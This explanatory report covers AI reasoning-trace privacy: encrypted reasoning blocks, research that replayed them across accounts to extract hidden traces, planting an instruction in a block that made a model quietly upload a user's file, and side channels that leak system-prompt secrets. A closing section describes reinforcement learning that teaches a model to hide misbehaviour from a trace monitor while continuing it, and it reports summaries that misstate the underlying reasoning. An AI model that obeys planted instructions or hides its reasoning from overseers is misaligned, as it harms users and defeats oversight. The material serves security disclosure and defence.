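OpenAI began hiding raw reasoning from users in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* that OpenAI's announcement treated the hidden trace as something for the company to monitor. OpenAI argued that monitoring would work only if the company didn't train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to users, and it didn't want users to see reasoning without that training. It also cited competitive advantage as a factor.

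Competitors can use traces for *distillation*, which means training their own model on the output of a better one. A trace gives the competitor's model the steps that led to an answer to imitate, as well as the answer itself.

A trace can also contain material that the provider trained the model to leave out of its answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a request about car theft that Claude Opus 4.8 answered with harmless advice for manufacturers, while its trace listed weaknesses that thieves exploit. Personal data can likewise appear in a trace but not in the answer, as in the hidden leaks that Otroshi Shahreza found.

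A provider that hides the trace can leave such material in it. Training the model to avoid the material instead could make the trace less useful for monitoring. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a developer guide from 2025, says the company's design lets Claude work through problems "with minimal internal restrictions" while maintaining safety standards.

To prevent copying, the provider has to hide the reasoning trace from the customer who paid for it. Protecting private information in the trace, such as a person's medical history, instead requires hiding the trace from anyone else who might get hold of that customer's logs.

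### What developers receive

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy.

| Provider | What the developer can read | Where the encrypted reasoning is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, if the developer requests one | In a field called "encrypted_content", if the developer requests it |
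| Anthropic | A summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings | In the "signature" field of each thinking block |
| Google | A summary, if the developer requests one | In a "thought signature" |

Some developers see no reasoning at all. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

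A request for a summary can also fail to produce one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that this sometimes happened with the older o3 model, particularly when it had access to tools.

### What a summary leaves out

A separate model writes the summary, and it is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning. People outside the provider can't normally check the summary against the trace, but Panfilov and colleagues were able to because they had recovered the traces of several commercial models.

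The researchers used problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and kept only the recovered traces whose length was within 5% of the provider's count. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They read each trace alongside its summary.

Nine of the 18 Claude traces stated the answer before deriving it. The researchers counted eight summaries of these nine traces that also gave the answer first. The ninth summary replaced "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates", which made a check look like an original solution.

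Another summary presented a guess from the trace as an established value, then gave the correct value two sentences later. One GPT-5.6 Sol summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and left out all the mathematics.

Summaries also leave out much of the detail. On a separate set of programming problems, Claude's traces were about five times as long as its summaries. Some GPT traces also contained long stretches of broken, barely readable text, which a fluent summary would hide.

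The comparison covered only 33 traces, all from mathematics problems, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes summaries contain than of how common they are. It also didn't test whether summaries repeat personal data. A summary of the reasoning behind Jane's appointment could easily mention her asthma, since that is why she wants to see a doctor. Developers who display or store summaries should filter them in the same way as answers.

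### One block, two requests

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, but the provider may have promised not to keep it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not retain their prompts or responses after processing a request, so the customer's software has to store the conversation and send it back with each new request. Encrypting the reasoning lets the software store it without being able to read it.

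Suppose Jane's assistant uses a service of this kind to book her doctor's appointment.

| Step | What happens | Where the reasoning is |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The assistant's software sends its instructions, Jane's profile and her request. | The model hasn't written any yet |
| First response | The model reasons about Jane's asthma and decides to look up free appointments. The provider returns a tool call and an encrypted block, and keeps neither. | In the block, on the assistant's server |
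| Tool call | The software contacts the clinic, which offers Thursday at 10 a.m. | Still in the block |
| Second request | The software sends everything again, along with the block and the clinic's reply. | In the block, on its way to the provider |
| Second response | The provider decrypts the block. The model continues from its earlier reasoning and accepts the appointment. | Briefly in the model's context, and still in the assistant's logs |

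Without the block, the model might have to work out again why it wanted the appointment times. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says developers using Claude are strictly required to return the blocks only when the model uses tools.

Providers haven't published the details of their encryption, but outside tests suggest they use *authenticated encryption*. This makes the text unreadable without a secret key and adds a tag, a code calculated from the text and the key. If anyone changes the text, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. The tag can also cover unencrypted information attached to the block, such as the customer's account number. Providers could have used this to stop one customer from using another's blocks, but tests in 2026 showed they hadn't.

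### What Matthew Green found

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026; not the Green who co-wrote *Leaky Thoughts*) tested encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. He got an error when he changed the encrypted text, but the providers accepted unchanged blocks in a different conversation, even one on another customer's account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other OpenAI models.

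Accepting a block doesn't prove that the model uses its contents, so he looked for evidence in the answers. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. He then added the block to a new session on a different account, and the answer included the same number, although he hadn't asked for it.

He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. If so, the privacy of customers who had paid for zero data retention depended on the same key as everyone else's. However, he couldn't reliably extract secrets this way. When he told a model not to reveal something, it mostly complied, even after he moved the block to a new session.

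He had more success with information that encryption doesn't hide. More reasoning produces a larger block, uses more tokens and takes longer. In one experiment, an app's instructions contained a secret that the model would not reveal. He made the model reason briefly if a given bit of the secret was 0 and at length if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases.

He ran 80 trials, 10 for each bit of an eight-bit secret, and could tell the bits apart by the size of the blocks. Response time gave a very similar signal, which makes the problem more serious because someone using an ordinary chat app can time the response without access to the block.

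Better encryption wouldn't solve this problem. Matthew Green suggests that models may have to decide whether a request is acceptable before they reason about the secret, but notes that this decision often requires reasoning too. Keeping the secret out of the context avoids this difficulty.

He reported both findings to the providers. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation.

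### Blocks that worked in any account

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked across conversations, customers and, in most cases, models from the same provider, which had serious security implications.

This flexibility was legitimately useful because a customer might switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a task, and the new model would need the earlier reasoning. But it also made a trace only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. Providers train their best models to refuse requests for their raw reasoning, while their cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. The researchers got cheaper models from all three providers to write out reasoning from stronger ones. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, because no other Claude model they tested could use its blocks.

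The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the token count each provider reported, using 120 programming problems per model. For each provider, the median recovered trace matched the reported length, and 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of it. Texts of the same length can have different words, but the text recovered from Claude Opus 4.7 in another test contained the name, street address and date of birth of an invented person from the original task. A model making up plausible reasoning would be very unlikely to guess those details.

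The flaw also exposed old conversations. Developers often publish logs of AI agents at work so that others can check or reuse them, and many of these logs include encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 traces from them. They found at least one sensitive item in 0.3% of the traces and 4.9% of the logs.

| Type of item | All logs | Excluding benchmark tests | Excluding benchmark tests, found only in the reasoning |
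|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical details, such as file paths and web addresses | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

(The table counts each distinct item once.)

Many of the 367 items of personal data came from benchmark tests with invented users, so the count overstates the harm to real people. Credentials were a more serious problem. Outside the benchmark tests, the researchers found 62 API keys, which give software access to a service, and 33 passwords.

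Of the 704 items from ordinary sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible log. Users may have deleted some of them before publishing, and the model may have taken others from its memory of earlier sessions. When a user asked an agent to remove sensitive information from a log, the model often repeated that information in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove, so the request could itself create a leak.

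These counts are approximate. A language model labelled the items under instructions to count doubtful ones as real, which may have inflated the totals. But it judged only 6,950 of the 27,165 traces that an earlier check had flagged, so it may also have missed some items.

An attacker could also use a block to plant instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a block containing a hidden instruction, then asked for a script to edit a presentation. The model wrote a script that made the edit but also uploaded the file to an outside server. A user who resumed a shared session with a block like this in it could not read the instruction.

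### Tying each block to its conversation

Providers can prevent these attacks by *binding* each block to where it came from. Suppose the provider attaches the account number of Jane's assistant to the block and includes that number when computing the tag. If a stranger copies the block from a log and sends it from another account, the provider sees that the account numbers differ and rejects the block before any model reads it. Changing the number on the block wouldn't help the stranger, because the tag would no longer match.

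This would still let customers move blocks between their own conversations. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose attaching a value that also depends on the conversation and the previous block:

- Value attached to block *n* + 1 = H(user ID ∥ session ID ∥ H(reasoning in block *n* ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code. The symbol ∥ means joining two pieces of text, and the salts are extra values added before hashing. If someone moves the block to another conversation or puts it after a different block, the provider calculates a different value and rejects the block.

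A stricter version would bind the block to everything before it, but this would interfere with legitimate changes to the conversation. Software for long tasks often shortens old messages to save space, and users sometimes branch a conversation to try two approaches. The proposed scheme allows such changes, but someone who replays an entire conversation in order can still pass its checks.

All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues say in an online summary of the study that providers tightened their checks, for example by including session information so that a block works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

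According to an Anthropic help page, developers using the accounts and models affected by the company's changes get an error if they have altered the system prompt, tools or messages before a thinking block. They can drop the block and continue, but the model then loses that part of its reasoning.

Binding new blocks doesn't protect old ones in public logs. To protect those, the provider has to retire its old keys and refuse any block that it encrypted with them. This also prevents customers from resuming old sessions, unless the provider checks who owns each session and issues new blocks.

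A provider could instead store the reasoning and give the customer only a random reference number. The logs would then contain nothing to decrypt, but the provider would need more storage and could no longer promise to retain no data.

People who hold logs can't remove private information from encrypted reasoning blocks because they can't read them, and software that searches for passwords won't find any in encrypted text. Panfilov and colleagues advise removing every reasoning block before sharing a log if the agent had access to anything private. The session then can't resume with its earlier reasoning, but this matters little if the log is only a record.

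If a log has already been shared with its blocks, its owner should assume others have seen everything the model reasoned about. The safest response is to replace every password and key the agent could access, including any the owner deleted from the visible text. Logs on company systems also need checking, since they probably contain more private data than the ones people choose to publish.

### Getting the reasoning without the block

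Even with secure blocks, the model has to read its own reasoning, so a user may be able to get it to reveal some. Lu and colleagues tested this on open models, whose internal traces they could record. They measured the overlap between the internal trace and the reasoning shown to the user on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. With Qwen3 14B, a simple request to repeat the reasoning gave an overlap of 0.132, and their best method raised it to 0.482.

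However, the method also changed how the model reasoned. Its internal trace had an overlap of only 0.263 with its trace for an ordinary request, so users saw a partial copy of unusual reasoning. Training the model to resist such manipulation reduced the overlap between the internal trace and the visible reasoning to 0.154. The researchers did not test commercial models, which may have stronger protections.

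They also measured how useful the exposed reasoning would be to a competitor by training a smaller model on it. The smaller model scored 71.0% on a mathematics test before training and 75.8% after training on exposed reasoning that had led to correct answers. Training on summaries instead lowered the score to 69.3%, and training on answers alone lowered it to 25.5%. In this test, withholding the full trace made copying much less useful.

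Competitors can still rebuild some of what the summaries leave out. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a detailed trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Zhang's team used this method on output from GPT-5.4 mini and trained a smaller model on the rebuilt traces. The smaller model scored 76.0% on the same mathematics test, compared with 68.4% for a model trained on the answers alone.

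## Checking for secrets that show without being stated

A secret can affect a reply without appearing in it, because a model that is avoiding a secret value writes slightly differently from one that isn't. Someone who knows how the model normally writes might work out what it is avoiding.

### What a missing digit reveals

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to protect the digit 7, and a user asks for 50 random digits. The model avoids 7 and picks evenly from the other nine. A filter that searches the reply for 7 would find nothing to block. But the chance that another digit is also missing is only about 2.5%, so the user can almost always tell which digit the model is protecting.

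Real models don't pick numbers evenly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that open models give to each number. For models trained to follow instructions, 7 was the most likely choice between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 tests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls. If a model that usually picks 7 answers 3, it may be avoiding 7 because 7 is the secret. If the secret is 4, the model will probably still answer 7, and the user learns very little.

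The numbers a model picks in place of a forbidden one can also be a clue. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number between 1 and 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. An observer who has studied a model can therefore look for numbers that appear too often as well as numbers that are missing.

### A guessing game for measuring the leak

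Fairoze and colleagues turn this idea into a test called the *predicate inference game*. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the context, such as "the secret digit is 7". The attacker can send the model ordinary requests and has to guess whether the statement is true:

- φ(*c*) is 1 if the statement is true of the context *c*, and 0 if it is false.
- The attacker sends *k* requests, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and receives the replies *r*₁ to *r*ₖ.
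- The attacker guesses *b*, which is 0 or 1, and wins if *b* = φ(*c*).

The attacker prepares by querying the same model through its public service. They write their own system prompts with secrets they have chosen, so they know the right answer for each reply. From these replies, they estimate P(*r* | *p*, *b*), the probability of reply *r* to request *p* when the right answer is *b*. In the game itself, they multiply the probabilities of the replies they receive and choose the answer with the higher total:

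- L_b = P(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × … × P(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*)

In the example with random digits, suppose the attacker receives three replies of 10 digits each and checks only whether they contain a 7. None do. If the secret is 7, this is certain, so L₁ = 1. If the secret is another digit, the chance that a reply contains no 7 is (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31%, so L₀ = 0.31³, or about 0.03. The attacker guesses that the secret is 7, and the three replies together are fairly strong evidence for this, though one alone would have been weak.

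To recover a whole number, the researchers asked which of 10 values each digit had, instead of yes-or-no questions. Their decoders, mostly small language models, assign a probability to each possible digit.

A developer can use the same method to test an assistant before release. They insert invented secrets, collect replies to typical requests and train a decoder on most of those replies. If the decoder beats chance on the rest, the assistant is leaking. As a control, Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on replies with shuffled secrets, and those decoders had almost no advantage over chance. If a decoder fails, the assistant may still be leaking, because a better decoder might succeed.

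### Recovering numbers from eight commercial models

The main experiment used secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 random secrets and collected 10 replies to each request. The 18 types of request included requests for recipes, quizzes and lists of random numbers. None of the eight models revealed a secret in 160 direct attempts to extract one.

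The decoders nevertheless recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. With eight-digit secrets, they did best on Gemini, recovering 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance. The decoders recovered 99% of one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano, but they learned almost nothing from either model about two-digit secrets and nothing measurable about longer ones.

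The result for four-digit secrets from Opus depended on the attacker choosing each request based on earlier replies. The attacker first asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and guesses the secret's first digit, then asks for numbers that start with that digit, and so on. This probably works because a number missing from a list of 100 is weak evidence when there are 10,000 possibilities, but much stronger evidence when only 10 remain. Compared with fixed requests, the method raised the recovery rate from 44% to 82% for Opus but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini.

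Accuracy counts only whether the decoder's top guess is right. *Channel entropy* measures how much uncertainty about the secret remains after the attack:

- Channel entropy = the average of −log₂ *q* for each digit, added up over all the digits

Here *q* is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct digit. A decoder that has learned nothing assigns each digit a probability of 0.1, which leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret. If it assigns each of the two correct digits a probability of 0.5, 2 bits remain in total. If it assigns each a probability of 1, no uncertainty remains.

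| Model, two-digit secrets | Digits recovered | Channel entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 10% | 6.64 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits |

The two columns can come from different attacks because the researchers report the best combination of request and decoder separately for each measure. A decoder could also recover all the secrets but leave about 2.06 bits of uncertainty, if it gave every correct digit a probability of 0.49 and every other digit less.

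These best results show the most that leaked in any setting, so an attacker should expect less. When the researchers used the same type of decoder throughout and averaged three training runs, the channel entropy for Opus was about 4.2 bits instead of 2.06.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. They also need to know which model it is, although decoders trained on one model worked partly on some others. The system prompt has to single out the secret as something to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular value to avoid.

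At list prices from August 2026, preparing an attack on two-digit secrets in Opus needed at least 4,000 queries and cost about $54. Preparing the attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. But the victim never sees these queries, because the attacker sends them to the public service. The attacker can then use the resulting decoder against anyone with the same model.

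Requests for lists of numbers leaked by far the most, but ordinary users seldom make them. The researchers therefore also tested one-digit secrets with 178 real chatbot requests, removing every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder that used only the meaning of the remaining text identified the secret in 61.3% of tests with Opus. With GPT-5.4, reply length alone was enough to identify it in 41.3% of tests. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

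In another test, the researchers used personal memories instead of numbers. They gave Opus 4.6 random selections of facts about a fictional user from CIMemories, and a decoder tried to tell from Opus's emails which facts were in its context. The decoder flagged 63.8% of the facts that were present, but also 31.9% of those that were absent. A language model that looked for explicit mentions flagged 8.2% of the present facts and 2.4% of the absent ones. The test covered only one user's profile. It is good evidence that unmentioned facts affect the writing, but an attacker couldn't rely on a decoder with so many false alarms.

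Fairoze and colleagues also extracted secrets from a realistic personal agent by inserting instructions that made it encode them in its replies.

### Stronger instructions can make numbers easier to guess

The researchers attribute much of the leakage to *suppression*, the model's avoidance of the value it must protect:

- Suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

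Any given two-digit number should make up 1% of random two-digit numbers. If a model writes the secret only 0.1% of the time, its suppression is 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more generally leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that barely do. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

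Better evidence comes from placing other numbers in the context alongside the secret. With three other two-digit numbers present, the decoder recovered the secret from Opus in 37.9% of tests but the other numbers in only 0.7%, no better than chance. This suggests that a number was recoverable because the model was keeping it secret, not merely because it was in the context.

When the secret was one line in a memory file and the context contained many other numbers, recovery fell to 2.9% for Opus and 1.1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A crowded context can therefore hide a secret in some models, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

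The researchers also varied the wording of the instruction. The terse version gave the secret and said to keep it private. The verbose version was a formal policy that prohibited the model from stating, paraphrasing or encoding the secret and from confirming guesses. The table gives the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where random guessing would recover 0.1.

| Model | Terse instruction | Standard instruction | Verbose instruction |
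|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.054 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.170 | 0.420 | 0.618 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.241 | 0.231 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

A more forceful instruction made the secret much easier to recover for Opus, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet. The wording made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it avoided the secret almost completely in every case.

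These results come from a single training run with only 10 test secrets. The decoder also learned only from replies under the standard instruction, so an attacker who trained a decoder on replies under the terse instruction might recover more. The fall in suppression suggests that there was less to find, but the low scores don't prove that a terse instruction is safe.

### Stories that point towards a secret or away from it

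In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found that secrecy instructions usually reduce leakage. They gave models a secret word, such as "violin", and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one whose prompt had contained a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

No story contained its secret word, but many were easy to match to it. With the secret "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, four of the five main models scored 97% to 100%. An instruction not to reveal or hint at the word lowered the scores of Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6 by 20 to 27 percentage points. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction.

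GPT-5.4 fell from 99% to 42%, which is below chance. A score well below 50% still leaks information about the secret, because a reader who is usually wrong can usually be right by choosing the other story. The effect was clearer when Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to actively hide it | Actively hide, with the reader's choices reversed |
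|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

With the stronger instruction, models wrote about things unlike the secret. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over 90 miles an hour. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could guess the word from the missing lighthouse, just as a user could guess 7 from its absence in a list of digits.

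Active hiding did make the word harder to name. A reader with up to 20 guesses and no list to choose from named the secret for 45 of 210 texts under the ordinary secrecy instruction and for only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. So the stronger instruction may help against someone who has no idea what the secret is, but much less against someone choosing between a few possibilities. Reversing the choices also requires knowing that the model was avoiding the word.

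### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ in how much the secret affects the output before the model is told to hide it. A word in the prompt draws a story towards its theme even without a secrecy instruction. Adding one counteracts that pull, so at first the story becomes harder to match to the word. If the instruction is strong enough, the model overshoots and writes conspicuously about something else. A number in the context seems to have little pull of its own, since the decoder couldn't recover the unprotected numbers. Instructions to protect a number therefore make the model avoid it when there is little pull to cancel out.

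A secret leaks through any difference it makes to what the model writes, whether the text moves toward the secret or away from it. The ideal instruction would exactly cancel the secret's influence, but the right strength would vary with the model, the secret and the task. When the models were told to actively hide the word, DeepSeek's leakage came close to chance, and the other models steered too far away from the word.

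The studies also measure leakage differently. Holtzman and West's reader had no training and looked for a resemblance between the word and the story, so avoidance lowered its score. Fairoze and colleagues trained each decoder on the model it would attack, so the decoder could learn that a missing number was a clue. A trained decoder might find leaks in the stories that scored near 50%.

Evidence from inside models supports part of this explanation. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained classifiers to detect a concept from the activations of three small models. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt prohibited it and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. The classifiers show that the information was present, but not that the models used it, and the effect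 on the written text was small.

### An answer that guides the reasoning without appearing in it

A related problem affects written reasoning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied making training data by giving a model a question and its answer and having it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. The reasoning is supposed to look as if the model had worked out the answer itself, so developers often tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

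The researchers measured the answer's influence in three ways. The simplest was how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. Another was how much easier the answer became to predict for someone who had read the reasoning. The third, *trajectory anchoring*, compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

- Trajectory anchoring = the average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with it)

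If seeing the answer makes the model much more certain about what to write next, the answer is guiding the reasoning, even if none of the answer's words appear in it.

The instruction to hide the answer slightly lowered the scores for shared words (from 41.9 to 40.2) and predictability (from 52.3 to 50.6), but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it.

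Results improved when the model first wrote an outline of steps such as "plan" and "infer", without the answer's details, and then wrote the reasoning from the outline. The three scores fell to 30.3 for shared words, 33.3 for trajectory anchoring and 40.8 for predictability. The model could still see the answer during both steps, and the answer still influenced the reasoning.

This study wasn't about privacy, and its task required the reasoning to reach the answer, so some influence was unavoidable. But if privacy instructions work the same way, telling Jane's assistant not to mention her asthma in its reasoning could hide the asthma's influence without reducing it.

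### Defences that leave the secret in place

Holtzman and West tested *decoys* by telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret and to mention neither. With Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, about chance, while the decoy scored 71%. With Opus and DeepSeek, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. Sonnet showed no such shift.

A decoy changes which word the reader is likely to guess, but it doesn't make the writing neutral. It would probably be less effective against someone who had studied the model's behaviour with decoys. Just adding other numbers to the context doesn't protect a PIN in the same way, because the model doesn't avoid those numbers. An operator could tell the model to protect several false PINs as well, but neither study tested this.

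Less open-ended tasks also leak less. Short jokes scored between 46% and 55%, because the models tended to repeat the same few jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, but told a joke about a library in all 15 runs without a secret. The atom joke could therefore reveal that there was a secret, though not which one. Fixed forms and standard replies should help for the same reason, as long as the choice between them doesn't depend on the private data.

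Fairoze and colleagues did not test whether adding random changes to replies or making them all the same length would help. They suggest training models to write a protected number as often as they write any other number. This could work for a short PIN, but it is unclear how to apply it to facts that can take any form, such as a medical history.

*DP-Fusion*, a method from Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), limits the secret's influence on each token. The model runs once with the private text and once without it, and software blends the two sets of probabilities:

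- Blended probability = λ × probability with the private text + (1 − λ) × probability without it

Suppose the model would choose 7 as the next digit 10% of the time without seeing the secret, but never after seeing it. With λ = 0.2, the blended probability is 8%, so 7 appears almost as often as it would if the model couldn't see the secret. For each token, the software chooses the largest λ that keeps the result within a set distance of the run without the private text. This mathematically limits what an attacker can learn, whatever requests they send.

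*DP-Fusion*'s limit on the influence of private text holds only if a detector has first labelled all of that text. The allowed influence also adds up over the tokens of a long reply, and each category of private data needs another run of the model. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so most developers who use hosted models can't use it. *DP-MIND* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind don't systematically address contexts of a million tokens. Thareja and colleagues designed *DP-Fusion* for rewriting documents, so its usefulness for assistants is untested.

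### Taking the secret out of the context

If λ is 0, the probability of each reply is the same whatever the secret is, as if the private text had been redacted from the context. In the guessing game, L₀ and L₁ are then equal, and the channel entropy of a two-digit secret stays at 6.64 bits however many requests the attacker sends. Of the measures discussed here, only removal leaves nothing to infer about the secret's value, regardless of the model's behaviour or the decoder's skill.

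The rest of the context must not depend on the secret either. A placeholder such as PHONE_1 shows that the user has a phone number, though not what it is. The length of a redacted passage can also be a clue, so *DP-Fusion* replaces the passage with the same number of tokens as the original.

A PIN or password can stay out of the context, but Jane's asthma has to be included while the assistant writes to her doctor. Using a separate context for each task at least stops the asthma from affecting the message to the restaurant.

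## Avoiding training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning

A secret can still influence a model's text when the model is instructed not to mention it. Training a model not to mention things carries the same risk, and the effect lasts beyond a single request. If a developer penalises private data in reasoning traces, such as a mention of someone's asthma, the model may learn more broadly to leave out whatever a checker penalises, including signs that it is doing something wrong.

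### How a penalty can remove the words and leave the behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

Suppose a developer trains Jane's assistant this way to fill in restaurant booking forms. One form has an optional box for the customer's age, and the grader wrongly marks the form incomplete if the box is empty, so the assistant learns to send Jane's age. The developer notices ages in the traces and adds a penalty of 0.5 points for any trace that mentions an age.

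| What the assistant does | Points for the form | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the age in its trace and sends it | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mentions the age in its trace and decides not to send it | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't mention the age and doesn't send it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention the age but sends it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the behaviour in the last row and gives the lowest score to the assistant that considered Jane's age and correctly withheld it. Ages disappear from the reasoning traces, but the assistant still sends Jane's age to the restaurant, and an overseer can no longer see why.

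Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reinforcement learning against a monitor of the reasoning trace can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it, according to the summary in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. Their monitor checked for misbehaviour, not personal data, but a privacy penalty would work the same way, with a detector that reads the trace and lowers the reward when it finds personal data.

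A privacy penalty also makes it harder to notice that a model has learned to hide its reasoning, because the developer wants private words to disappear from the traces. A test that counts those words gives a perfect score whether or not the model is hiding its reasoning. By contrast, when a misbehaviour monitor stops finding anything, a careful developer may wonder whether the model has learned to hide the misbehaviour.

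### Which measures put pressure on the model

Privacy measures differ in how much they reward a model for the way its trace looks. The table runs from least pressure to most.

| Measure | Does the model learn from it? | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting a copy of the trace | No | The original, if someone keeps it |
| Editing the trace before the answer, as in RANA | No | The original, if the software saves it before editing |
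| Steering the model as it writes, as in SALT | No | Only the steered trace |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned traces, as in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* | Yes, by imitation | Whatever the model still writes |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for private data in answers | Yes, by indirect reward | Whatever the model still writes |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for private data in traces | Yes, by direct reward | Whatever the model still writes |

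The first three methods don't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch them off. An overseer who distrusts a steered trace can run the same request without steering and compare the two. A developer can also remove an adapter, but undoing training that changes the weights themselves requires going back to an earlier copy of the model.

Fine-tuning is probably safer than reinforcement learning because the model copies fixed examples and gets no reward for finding a phrase that the detector misses. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* uses fine-tuning partly for this reason, and notes that nobody knows how much pressure training can put on a trace before the trace becomes less useful for monitoring. The paper's examples also taught the model to follow instructions about style and format, not to suppress any particular behaviour.

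But imitation may still teach a model what its reasoning should look like. A reader commenting on a review by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that fine-tuning on traces could make a model's reasoning "look nice" even if the model would otherwise have reasoned openly about misaligned goals, but is unsure how much this matters in practice. If it does, cleaned traces are an obvious case, since every example shows the model leaving something out.

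The order of the last three rows is based on judgement rather than measurement. A large amount of fine-tuning could change a model more than a small amount of reinforcement learning.

### Using an output filter as a reward

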